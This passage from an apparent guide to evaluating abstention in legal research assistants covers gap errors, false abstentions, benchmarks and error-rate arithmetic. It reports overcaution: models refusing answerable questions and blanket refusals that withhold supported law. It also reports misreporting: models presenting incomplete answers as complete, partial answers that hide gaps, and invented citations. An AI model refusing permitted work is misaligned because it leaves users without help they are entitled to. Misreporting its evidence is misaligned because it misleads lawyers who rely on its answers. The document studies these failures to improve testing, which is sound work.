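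| Correctly says that the evidence is sufficient | 1.5, plus a score for the quoted evidence and the answer |

If the order is missing, a model earns only 0.5 points for claiming it has enough evidence, even if its answer is right, and 1.5 for reporting the gap. The answer from memory never affects the reward. Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 annotated examples and report that it was more accurate overall than much larger models on two datasets. For unreported orders, a builder should remove the option to add an answer from memory.

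Li and colleagues also tie the target to the evidence, but without reinforcement learning. They use three versions of each question, and when the supporting evidence is missing, the target is an abstention even if the model remembers the answer. Franzone and colleagues do the same with a preference rule that ranks an abstention above a correct but unsupported answer.

These methods depend on accurate labels. Kochergin and Konovalov often found contexts that lacked the listed source but contained the answer elsewhere. Labeling such a context insufficient teaches the model to abstain despite good evidence. Removing the topic family reduces this risk in a numbered manual, but court opinions have no such numbering. A separate checker, such as RINSE from Chen and colleagues, could screen for mislabeled contexts before training.

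### Over-refusal and later training

A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily better at recognizing missing evidence. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained in every task with contradictory evidence, but that models can also abstain when the passages support a valid answer. It suggests that some models abstain because they have trouble producing the answer, and concludes that a high abstention rate doesn't always make a system more useful.

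Some common scores can hide this problem. In Li and colleagues' test, the model that abstained on everything scored 66.7 percent on F1 for abstention. F1 combines precision, the share of abstentions that were right, with recall, the share of missing-evidence questions on which the model abstained. Half the test questions lacked evidence, so the model had 50 percent precision and 100 percent recall without reading anything. The builder should use a paired test, like the one for missing tools, that runs each question with and without its supporting passage. The results should include the error rate for each condition.

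The builder should also vary how the test simulates missing evidence. If every training example replaces a passage with results from one search engine, some tests should use another engine or remove only part of the evidence. Otherwise, a good score could mean that the model learned to recognize the replacement procedure rather than missing evidence.

Later training can undo abstention training. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention after successive stages of training in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released intermediate versions. The early stages improved abstention on most types of question. But on questions whose context lacked necessary details, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data had few such questions. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention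 further. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on answers, its abstention rate also fell, from 8.2 percent to zero.

A law firm could cause this loss by accident. Suppose it takes a model that abstains well and fine-tunes it on 5,000 of the firm's best memos to teach it the firm's style. Every memo reaches a conclusion, because lawyers didn't finish memos when they couldn't find the necessary sources. The firm should add examples with missing sources to the new training data and repeat the paired test before lawyers use the updated model.

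## Writing a useful abstention

When a model abstains, the lawyer still has to decide what to do next, and the wording of the reply can help or mislead her. Suppose she asks the firm's assistant on what grounds Judge Reyes refuses to compel arbitration. The firm has the register of the judge's rulings but none of her orders. The assistant could reply in three ways:

- "I'm unable to answer that question."
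- "Judge Reyes has issued no orders explaining why she refuses to compel arbitration."
- "I don't know her usual grounds, because I don't have her orders. The court's register lists 30 rulings on these motions in unsealed cases from January 2024 through June 2026. She granted 21 and refused 9. Appellate opinions describe two of the refusals, and in both she found the clause unfair, but appealed rulings may not be typical. I haven't checked for rulings after June. The county clerk has all nine orders, and I can list the cases."

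The first reply is true but doesn't help the lawyer decide whether to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or give up. The second is false because it presents a gap in the firm's collection as a fact about the judge. The third gives her a task that would take an afternoon and has a good chance of success, and the system already has nearly everything it needs to write that reply.

| Content of the reply | In the example | Where the system gets it |
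|---|---|---|
| What it searched | The register and appellate opinions | The log of tool calls |
| What it didn't search | Rulings after June 2026 | The tools' statuses and the coverage record |
| What would settle the question | The nine orders | The sufficiency checker's list of missing facts |
| Who probably has it | The county clerk | The coverage record |
| What it can say anyway | The counts and the two appeals | The retrieved documents |

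A model can also make up details in an abstention, such as a case number for the clerk to look up. Ordinary code should therefore use records to fill in the case details and who holds the source. It isn't always obvious whom to ask. For sealed documents, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa's *Sealed Document Request* page recommends first asking the party that filed the document, then the clerk's office, which charges a fee and gives copies only to people entitled to them.

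People without lawyers need plainer wording, and the model often needs to ask them a question. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026), about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. These litigants often leave out important facts and are the least able to notice a model's mistakes. "The order is outside the collection" may mean nothing to a tenant, so the model could instead say "I need to know which county you live in," which she can act on.

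### Judging answers by their warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should judge legal answers by their warrant, meaning whether legal authority justifies each statement that could change what the user does. An authority warrants a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies to the jurisdiction and stage of the case, is current, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. A dissent presented as binding law fails the last condition, even if it is quoted accurately.

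Whether the system chose the right kind of response is judged separately from whether its statements are warranted. The system can answer, narrow the claim, ask for a fact, warn, abstain or correct a false premise, and a good reply may do several of these. A reply with no unwarranted statements can therefore still fail because it withholds something useful that the law supports.

To illustrate this, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six test questions and three answers to each. One answer applies a default rule or accepts the question's premise, one is a broad refusal, and one gives only what the authority supports.

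| Question | Default answer | Warranted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do I have 30 days to appeal a federal civil judgment in my case against the Department of Veterans Affairs? | Yes (fails) | You have 60 days, because a federal agency is a party |
| Do I have 30 days if I lost to a private company? | Yes (passes) | Yes, if no federal party is involved |
| Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent from the same-sex marriage decision? | She wanted to leave marriage to the states (fails) | She joined the majority |
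| Does the *Casey* test still control challenges to abortion restrictions? | Yes (fails) | No, *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, though state law may differ |
| Does missing the deadline in Bankruptcy Rule 8002 deprive the court of jurisdiction? | Yes (fails) | The rule sets a deadline, but its effect depends on the statute and the circuit's case law |
| My landlord won't repair the heat. How many days do I have to file a claim? | Generally 30 (fails) | It depends on where you live and when you gave notice, but I can explain the usual steps |

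The refusal fails on all six. For the first question, it says that federal rules govern appeal deadlines and advises the user to consult a lawyer. That is accurate, but someone who read it on day 40 might wrongly assume the deadline had passed.

Most of these refusals are easy to fault because public authority answers the question. The last two questions are closer to a source gap, since the landlord question lacks facts that only the user has and the bankruptcy question needs case law that the system may not hold. In both cases, the system should answer what it can and identify what is missing. Under the proposed scoring, presenting an unsupported deadline as settled law earns zero for the choice of response, while a blanket refusal earns limited credit if a narrower answer was available. The lower score for a false deadline is sensible because it can make someone lose their case.

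Taranukhin and Shwartz haven't yet used their proposal to measure any real system. They wrote all 18 answers by hand, so the warranted ones had a perfect record by design. They also haven't checked their proposed harm weights against harm to actual users, or tested whether people act more sensibly after a narrowed answer. Their "warrant card", a record attached to each answer, lists the authority for every claim, but its minimum fields don't include what the system searched or who holds a missing document. A reply that sent the lawyer to the clerk might therefore score no better than one that only said the orders were missing.

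### Whether explaining an abstention helps

*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a tax-document assistant whose abstentions resemble the third reply about Judge Reyes. The assistant searches 298 public documents from the federal tax agency and the tax authorities of California and New York. It abstains when the best passage's similarity score is too low or when the model repeatedly fails to produce valid citations. It gives the reason in plain language and, if the search found something related, can show the closest passages and explain why they fall short.

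Shanivendra reports that, on 55 test questions, abstentions were correct 88 percent of the time and the system's average usefulness was 4.2 out of 5. But the evaluation didn't compare these abstentions with ones that gave no explanation, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped. The system's similarity cutoff would also miss the gap in the Reyes example.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with and without a reason. They showed 599 Americans prepared answers to 18 general-knowledge questions. Some answers were correct and some were false, and most participants also saw some refusals. Half of the groups that saw refusals also saw a short reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

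| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction with a bare refusal | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller gain with four refusals could be due to chance. Even with a reason, people liked refusals less than false answers, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Training an assistant on user ratings could therefore teach it to guess. Refusing some questions didn't make the other answers seem more accurate, so caution may not earn an assistant trust.

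These participants had no stake in the answers, and a one-line reason is much less useful than a list of nine cases and the name of the office that has them. Nahar and colleagues didn't test partial answers or what people did next, and chat logs provide limited evidence about the latter. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found that after a model declined a request it couldn't carry out, some users insisted that it could and others changed the request. But when a conversation ended, the logs couldn't show whether the user was satisfied or had given up.

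The reader of an abstention may also be another model, such as an agent using a search tool. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested different tool messages on unanswerable questions. Two models that tended to comply abstained an average of 79.5 percent of the time when the tool returned a bare refusal, no better than when it returned an empty list. An explanation raised the rate to 83.7 percent, and an explicit directive raised it to 92.5 percent. Stronger models complied less and often answered from memory. A message meant for a model should therefore include both a reason and an instruction, and the software still needs to check the answer.

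### Partial answers that mislead

The best evidence on how people act after a partial answer comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI model scored three possible causes. One group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the model's wrong predictions and a few right ones. For the conditions with withheld predictions, these clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when clinicians worked without AI.

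Before they started, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral wasn't an opinion either way. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as the absence of a diagnosis, or that the causes with scores came to mind more easily. Treatment accuracy was still higher when the wrong predictions were withheld (55 percent) than when they were shown (50 percent). The extra missed treatments seemed to come mostly from clinicians who had never used such a tool, though the study was too small to establish this.

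A lawyer could make the same mistake with the third reply. Because it describes only two refusals, both based on unfair clauses, she might conclude that the judge has no other grounds for refusing. It is safer to include what remains unknown, such as "The other seven refusals may rest on different grounds."

An abstention shouldn't include the model's unsupported guess, such as "she probably refused it because the clause was unfair". In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had 198 people look for animals in photographs that an AI model had found too uncertain to classify. People were right 58.4 percent of the time with no message and 61.9 percent when told only that the AI had deferred. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy, and people who saw a wrong prediction without being told that the AI had deferred were right less than half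 the time. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other tasks, and Jabbour and colleagues' results support that doubt, since deferral increased one kind of error in their study. But both studies found that seeing a wrong prediction made people more likely to give the wrong answer.

Some partial answers don't reveal that anything is missing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people respond to refusals, includes a style called "partial compliance", in which the model gives general information without mentioning that it is holding something back. If the source were missing, the equivalent would be answering the question about Judge Reyes with a page on California arbitration law. Every sentence might be correct, but the lawyer wouldn't learn that the assistant had none of the judge's orders.

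An honest partial answer can be wrong to give if the missing document could reverse it. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) contains 72 tasks built from invented company files. In most of them, the system lacks permission to read an important document. In one task, the visible documents support going ahead cautiously with a purchase, but a restricted annex reveals an uninsured liability that should block it. The correct response is to withhold the recommendation and report what is missing. Half of the tasks allow a partial answer, and the other half require the system to hold back if the evidence is incomplete.

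In early tests on the purchase tasks, Claude Haiku presented an incomplete answer as complete in 28.6 percent of the cases where evidence was missing, GPT-4o did so in 4.8 percent, and three other models never did. The models had more trouble identifying the missing material and the conclusions it affected, for which even Claude Opus scored only 0.74 out of 1. The test files included a note that restricted material existed, so models would probably do worse without that note.

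For Judge Reyes, the test is whether the nine orders could contradict what the assistant reports. The assistant can give the count of refusals because the orders can't change it, but they could easily contradict a statement about her usual grounds for refusing.

### Restricted documents

Naming the missing document is a problem when the lawyer isn't allowed to know about it. Suppose the firm's file for another client, Orchard Foods, holds two of the judge's orders. A specific notice would be "The Orchard Foods file has two relevant orders that you can't open. Ask the partner in charge." This is the most helpful reply, because the lawyer learns that her answer is incomplete and can request access. But it also reveals that Orchard Foods is a client with an arbitration dispute. Tallam's scoring rewards a model for naming the restricted area and the missing material, and doesn't penalize it for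 what this reveals.

In this case, the assistant can avoid the conflict by referring the lawyer to the court clerk, who has the same orders, and not mentioning the file. But the assistant can't always point to another source, because there may be no copy of a document such as an internal investigation report outside the firm.

A general notice would be "Some records may not be visible to you." American federal courts moved toward this kind of notice after a dispute over secret cases. The federal trial court in Washington, D.C., used to show "No such case" to anyone who entered the number of a case kept off the docket, according to RCFP, a press-freedom group. After learning of these cases, the court changed the message to "SEALED v. SEALED". The Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, urged other courts to do the same and later adopted a policy of listing each sealed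 case by number under a generic name, RCFP reports. The public has a strong interest in knowing how many cases its courts hear in secret, so it is reasonable to reveal that a sealed case exists. A law firm's other clients may object to a similar disclosure about their own matters.

The assistant reveals the least by not mentioning restricted files. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents with long-term memory, proposes that unknown, unavailable and withheld records should look the same to the user, because admitting that a record is withheld reveals that it exists. But the lawyer may then mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. Withholding this information also doesn't justify a false statement such as "No such case". The assistant can say "I found no such order in the documents you can open", which is true whether or not a restricted file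 has one.

A general notice can reveal as much as a specific one if it appears only when something is hidden. Let *h* be the share of questions that match a restricted file, and let *f* be how often the notice appears when nothing is hidden. If the notice always appears when something is hidden, then

P(hidden file | notice) = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

If *h* is 5 percent and *f* is zero, the notice proves that a file exists, and a curious employee could identify the firm's clients by asking about one company at a time. If the notice also appears on 20 percent of the other questions, the probability that a file exists when the notice appears is about 21 percent. If it appears on every answer, that probability stays at 5 percent and the notice reveals nothing, but the lawyer also can't tell from it that a particular answer is incomplete.

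Freedom-of-information regulators have reached the same conclusion about consistency. A public body may sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that it holds a document. *When to refuse to confirm or deny*, guidance from Jersey's regulator, JOIC, requires the body to give this reply every time someone requests that type of information, whether or not it holds any. The reason for a refusal can also reveal information. *How sections 23 and 24 interact*, guidance from the British regulator, ICO, points out that withholding a document under one section of the law shows that the document relates to a security body.

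A firm can separate permission to know that a document exists from permission to read it. A lawyer with only the first permission gets a notice about the specific document, for instance when the public docket lists an order whose text is sealed. Everyone else gets the same general notice on every answer, with the name of someone who can check the restricted files and decide what to disclose. The software should add this general notice rather than leave it to the model, which might mention a tool's "not authorized" output in some replies but not others.

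## Testing the finished system on questions with absent sources

Before lawyers rely on the assistant, the firm needs to know how often it answers when the source is missing and how often it abstains when the source is available. Testing the parts separately can't show this, because a sufficiency checker may correctly report that an order is missing and the model may still answer as if it had read the order. For the final test, the firm should therefore run the whole system on both questions whose sources are known to be absent and questions the system should be able to answer.

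### Making a source absent

The simplest method is to delete a document, as in the paired test for a trained model. The firm asks the system a question whose answer is in an order in the firm's index, then removes the order and asks again. Together, the two runs test for gap errors and false abstentions.

Deleting a document doesn't always make its contents unavailable, because another file may hold a copy, a later opinion may quote it, or the model may remember it. The firm also has to update the coverage record. If it deletes a ruling from the register of Judge Reyes's rulings but leaves the register marked "complete", the assistant will report that the ruling doesn't exist, which is the right conclusion from the records it has.

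Another method is to leave the collection unchanged and ask about something just outside it. For example, the firm's register ends in June 2026, so the question writer could ask about a ruling from that August. This tests whether the system notices that one detail falls outside a collection that otherwise fits the question. But the writer has to know everything in the collection. The writer also starts from documents the firm has, so the test covers only gaps close to them, while lawyers may ask about subjects on which the firm has nothing.

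A test can also use invented facts, as NeoQA does with its invented news stories, so that the model can't answer from memory when the passages lack the answer. This imitates a company's internal records well. But in real use, a model may be more likely to answer a question about a judge's orders if it has read about her, so a test with only invented names could underestimate gap errors.

Invented documents may also be unrealistic. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate roughly 500,000 documents for an imaginary company. The models defaulted to timestamps such as 123456789 and company names like "ACME", and wrote office chats that rarely strayed from the topic. A search system could benefit from such patterns. Once a benchmark is public, later models may also train on it, so a firm should keep its own invented files private.

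### Confirming that the answer is absent

If 5 percent of the supposed gap questions have an answer in the collection, a perfect system that finds those answers will seem to have a gap error rate of 5 percent. One failed search is weak evidence that an answer is absent. On the questions Sun and colleagues wrote, the top ten results included only 46 percent of the documents needed with vector search and 68 percent with keyword search.

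Sometimes the document is in the collection but its text is damaged. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) converted a 780-page financial report by the Indian state of Gujarat from PDF to plain text. The conversion put the digits of one deficit, 26,837.65 crore rupees, on one line and the punctuation on the next, so a search for that figure would find nothing. The report also prints 14,269 numbers with commas, which a search for the digits without commas would miss.

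A reasonable check has three steps:

1. Search with several methods and wordings, and read the combined results.
2. Have a strong model try to answer the question from the collection, and drop the question if it succeeds.
3. After the test, read every answer that a system gave to a gap question and check its sources.

The third step is efficient because, as Sun and colleagues point out, judging a proposed document is easier than proving that no better one exists among 500,000. But it corrects mistakes in only one direction. If every system abstains on a question that has an answer, nobody rechecks it and all the abstentions count as correct. The firm should therefore also recheck a sample of the questions on which every system abstains.

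### A perfect score on 20 questions

EnterpriseRAG-Bench, released in May 2026, has 500 questions about an imaginary company, 20 of them in a category called "Info Not Found". To write each of these 20, a model explored the company's files, read several documents on one subject, and chose closely related details that the documents didn't include. A search for the answer returns plausible documents, but any answer based on them would be made up. The correct response is to say that the information isn't available.

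Sun and colleagues tested a system that searched by keyword, one that searched by vector, and one that used an agent with file commands. All three got all 20 questions right. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 both wrote and judged the answers for all three systems, so the result is closer to one test of GPT-5.4 than to three independent tests. With only 20 questions, the true error rate could also still be as high as 14 percent.

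As with Anthropic's unavailable-tool prompts, a system that abstained on every question would get a perfect score in this category. The category also has little effect on the overall result, because a system that invented answers to all 20 questions would lose only 4 percentage points.

### What 42.7 percent measures

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a similar name, gave a much worse result. It turns 491 real questions from the logs of Chinese companies into 983 test cases in six fields, including law, medicine and energy. There are three groups of cases: those where the retrieved documents are noisy, those where they contradict each other and those where they lack the answer. Questions come with an average of about eight instructions, on matters such as the format, the intended reader and how to cite evidence.

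Miao and colleagues tested 13 models on all the cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the 227 cases with missing evidence, refusing 42.7 percent of them, or about 97. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters did worst, refusing 6.6 percent.

These figures are the share of responses that a judge model, Kimi K2 Thinking, classified as explicit refusals. The paper describes the Qwen model's other 93.4 percent as hallucinations, which is too strong, because under the judge's instructions an answer from memory counts as a failure even if it is right. This standard is sensible for unreported orders, but it means Claude's 57.3 percent failure rate isn't the rate at which it made false statements.

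Instructions on how to handle evidence, which about 30 percent of these cases lacked, made little difference. Only 2 of the 13 models refused significantly more often when they had one, and Claude refused slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Reasoning helped more. The reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model refused 18.1 percentage points more often than the ordinary version, the opposite of the pattern in AbstentionBench.

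The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But we can't attribute the difference between 42.7 and 100 percent to progress alone, because the two benchmarks differ in language, instructions and how their authors created the gaps. Neither number is a general measure of how well models recognize missing sources.

### Questions from newer articles

Another way to create a gap is to ask about events too recent for the collection or the model to cover. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, did this with questions they call CRUMQs. They listed the subjects in two public document collections and gathered up to 200 recent articles on each subject from Google News and several scientific archives. A language model then wrote questions that combined two to six passages, at least one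 of them from the new articles. Some questions also needed passages from the collection, so a system could find only part of the answer.

The finished set has 3,048 questions. When the systems could search only the original collections, 23 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses counted as acceptable on the benchmark, compared with 28 percent of GPT-5's and 24 percent of GPT-4o's. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, but the low scores suggest that a question is harder to recognize as unanswerable when part of its evidence is present.

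The models also gave the expected answer to 12 to 19 percent of the questions, although the source was supposed to be missing. They may have remembered some facts and guessed others. The collection may also have held some of the answers, because the check for absence had a model read only the top ten passages for each question. The test will weaken over time, since the training data for a 2026 model may include the articles that were new in 2025. A firm that uses this method should gather new articles each time it tests a new model.

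### Different kinds of unanswerable question

A question can lack a direct answer for reasons other than a missing document. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) starts with a question that the collection can answer and changes one thing to make it unanswerable. For example, the starting question might be whether Judge Reyes compelled arbitration in *Lund v. Ortega*, an invented case in which the register shows that she did so in March 2026.

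| Kind | Change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | A different entity, property, condition, time or scope | What reasons did she give in *Lund v. Ortega*? | Abstain and explain why |
| False premise | Contradict a fact | Why did she refuse arbitration in *Lund v. Ortega*? | Correct the premise |
| Underspecified | Remove an identifying detail | Did she compel arbitration in March? | Ask which case |
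| Ambiguous | Use a name that fits two things | Did she compel arbitration in the Ortega case, when there are two? | Ask which one |

CoverSynth then keeps the question only if one model confirms that it has the intended flaw and another tries and fails to answer it from the collection.

Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's models as agents in Claude Code. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on RepLiQA, a collection of fictional documents. The last column covers questions that people wrote for the collection and labeled as having no answer in it.

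| Model | Unsupported (13 questions) | False premise (9) | Underspecified (12) | Ambiguous (13) | Unsupported, written by people (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 85% | 6% | 5% | 26% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92% | 100% | 31% | 36% | 45% |
| Opus 5 | 95% | 100% | 42% | 62% | 47% |
| Opus 5.5 | 85% | 100% | 33% | 69% | 34% |

The models corrected false premises well but seldom recognized that a question lacked a necessary detail. At least for the two Opus models, this difference is much too large to attribute to the small number of questions. With 9 to 13 questions of each kind, one question can change a rate by about 10 points, so the small differences between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mean little.

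The most worrying result is in the last column, where Opus 5 recognized 95 percent of the generated questions without support but only 47 percent of those written by people. Some of the human-written questions may have had an answer elsewhere in the collection. CoverSynth's own check could also explain part of the difference. It discards a question if the checking model gives an unsupported answer, so it may remove the gaps that models fail to notice. On TechQA, a collection of technical support notes, the difference was much smaller, at 89 and 83 percent. Any firm that uses models to check its gap questions should have a person review some of the discarded ones.

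### The Stanford audit

The best-known test of commercial legal products dates from 2024. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running any, so they couldn't pick questions that made the products look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about particular places or recent changes in the law, 22 had a false premise and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

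The researchers, most of them at Stanford, read every response and put it in one of three groups. An accurate response was correct and cited a source that supported it. An incomplete response was a refusal or cited no source. A hallucinated response said something false or cited a source that didn't support it.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
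| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | about 18% |

Practical Law gave many incomplete responses because it searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, while the other two products could search cases and statutes. Its overall hallucination rate was about the same as that of Lexis, but it gave far fewer complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis.

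In another example, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided, so a citation checker would not have caught the error.

These percentages no longer describe any product on sale. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and saw responses change even during the study. Westlaw's product appeared to use GPT-4, which is several generations old. The percentages also never measured the error rate in ordinary use, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. Vendors were claiming at the time that searching real legal documents eliminates hallucinations, and the audit is still strong evidence against that claim.

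A lower hallucination rate today wouldn't necessarily mean that a product had become better at recognizing when sources are missing. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the search had found relevant documents. A model that interpreted those documents more accurately would hallucinate less without abstaining more often. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* gives more recent evidence that models choose a wrong holding when the right one is missing, but it tested models, not commercial research products.

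A firm comparing products now should run its own audit, using the Stanford design but new questions. Vendors have had time to fix their products' answers to the published questions, and Magesh and colleagues warn that such fixes may not solve the general problem.

### Reporting both errors

A test report should give the gap error rate and the false abstention rate side by side, with the number of questions behind each. It should also give the share of wrong answers to answerable questions, because an assistant can have the right source and misread it.

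The firm should check the answerable questions as carefully as the gap questions. Sharma and colleagues had Opus 5 answer questions using only the passages that a dataset listed as evidence. It was right on 90 percent of the human-written RepLiQA questions but only 61 percent of the TechQA ones. Some of the failures were probably model errors, but in other cases the listed passages seem to have been insufficient. Abstaining would be reasonable in those cases, but the test would wrongly count it as a false abstention.

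A system that runs out of time or searches can also look too cautious. On answerable TechQA questions from CoverSynth, Haiku 4.5 neither judged the question answerable nor cited a needed document in 82 of 300 runs. In 38 of these runs, it had reached the 50-step limit. The report should list such runs separately, since a higher limit might fix them but a lower threshold for answering wouldn't.

Each question should appear in several wordings. Lawyers often use different words from the documents, and some lawyers assume that a source exists, as Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT for cases. On EnterpriseRAG-Bench, the keyword system answered 79.4 percent of ordinary questions correctly but only 44.8 percent of those that avoided the document's own words. The two sets of questions covered different documents, which may explain part of the difference, but it is large enough to justify testing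 both styles.

A firm should also test with the exact instructions it will use, because they can change how often a model abstains. Magesh and colleagues tested GPT-4 for comparison with the legal products, and their prompt for it included "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary". That was a fair way to get definite answers with citations, but it discouraged abstention, so the results can't show how often GPT-4 would have abstained without that instruction.

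### Checking the automatic judge

A language model can grade thousands of responses, but people need to check its grades. Miao and colleagues compared their model judge with human labels on 50 responses to questions with missing evidence. The judge agreed with the human labels 87 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on the same task, so the judge was less reliable than a second expert would have been.

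When the researchers used two other judge models, the refusal rates changed by at most about 2 percentage points. That shows the judges were consistent, but they could all be making the same mistakes. Human labels aren't perfect either. In the Stanford audit, a fourth reviewer graded 48 responses without seeing the first grades and agreed with 85.4 percent of them.

Even a fairly good judge can distort a low error rate. Suppose a system makes 20 gap errors on 1,000 gap questions, and the judge catches 85 percent of real errors but also flags 3 percent of proper abstentions. It will flag 17 real errors and about 29 abstentions, so the measured rate will be 4.6 percent, although the true rate is 2 percent. If *s* is the share of real errors the judge catches and *f* is the share of proper abstentions it flags, the firm can estimate the true rate with

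true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, this gives (0.046 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03), or about 2 percent. The firm has to estimate *s* and *f* from responses that people have labeled. When errors are this rare, it is often simpler to have a person read everything the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

Code can check some parts of an answer without a judge. Tamang and colleagues require every number in an answer to appear verbatim in text the system read. For a legal assistant, the same check could cover docket numbers, dates and quotations. It would catch an invented docket number, but it would also reject a correct total the assistant had calculated. It can't determine whether a genuine number answers the question, so it can only supplement the judge.

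### How many questions are enough

If the assistant makes no errors on 100 gap questions, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 percent. This estimate comes from the rule of three, a shortcut for the same bound that applies to selective risk. After *n* questions without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence.

| Result | The true error rate could be as high as |
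|---|---|
| No errors in 20 | 14% |
| No errors in 100 | 3% |
| 1 error in 100 | 4.7% |
| 5 errors in 100 | 10% |
| No errors in 300 | 1% |

The rule assumes that the questions are independent, and different wordings of one question aren't. If 100 questions cover 10 missing orders, with 10 wordings for each, and the assistant treats all the wordings of a question alike, the test has only 10 independent results. The true error rate could then be as high as 26 percent. More wordings show how sensitive the assistant is to phrasing, but the firm needs more missing documents to estimate the error rate more precisely.

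The same arithmetic applies to each kind of gap. A test with 300 missing orders and 5 missing attachments gives a lot of information about how the system handles missing orders, but almost none about how it handles missing attachments.

### From the test to daily use

Test designers often make half the questions unanswerable so that they can measure both errors equally well. But a larger share of the released answers are wrong when more questions lack their sources, as happened with System A, so such a test doesn't show how often the answers lawyers receive will be wrong. In EnterpriseRAG, gaps make up 23 percent of the finished benchmark but only 12 of the 486 naturally occurring cases, or about 2.5 percent.

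The firm can correct for this by giving each group of questions its weight in actual use. Let *q* be the share of real questions whose source is missing, *e* the gap error rate, *a* the false abstention rate, and *w* the share of answerable questions that the assistant answers wrongly. If every answer without a source counts as wrong, the share of released answers that are wrong is

[*qe* + (1 − *q*)*w*] / [*qe* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)].

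Suppose the test finds that *e* is 10 percent, *a* is 8 percent and *w* is 4 percent.

| Share of questions with a missing source | Released answers that are wrong | Abstentions that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 37% |
| 20% | 7% | 74% |
| 50% | 14% | 92% |
| 80% | 33% | 98% |

Every row tests the same assistant. When few sources are missing, most of its answers are right, but most of its abstentions are unnecessary. When many are missing, almost all of its abstentions are justified, but a third of its answers are wrong.

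The kinds of gap also need weights that reflect how often each occurs in actual use. On RepLiQA, Opus 5 gave the right verdict on about 75 percent of CoverSynth's unanswerable questions if all four kinds count equally. If 70 percent of the unanswerable questions in actual use were of the unsupported kind and the other three kinds made up 10 percent each, the figure would be 87 percent. Weighting can't correct for a kind of gap that the test left out, or for constructed gaps that are easier than real ones.

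The firm can estimate *q* by drawing 200 questions at random from those its lawyers have asked and having someone look for the source of each answer. If the source is missing for 60 of them, *q* is about 30 percent and probably between 24 and 37 percent. With the error rates above, between 7.5 and 10 percent of the released answers would then be wrong.
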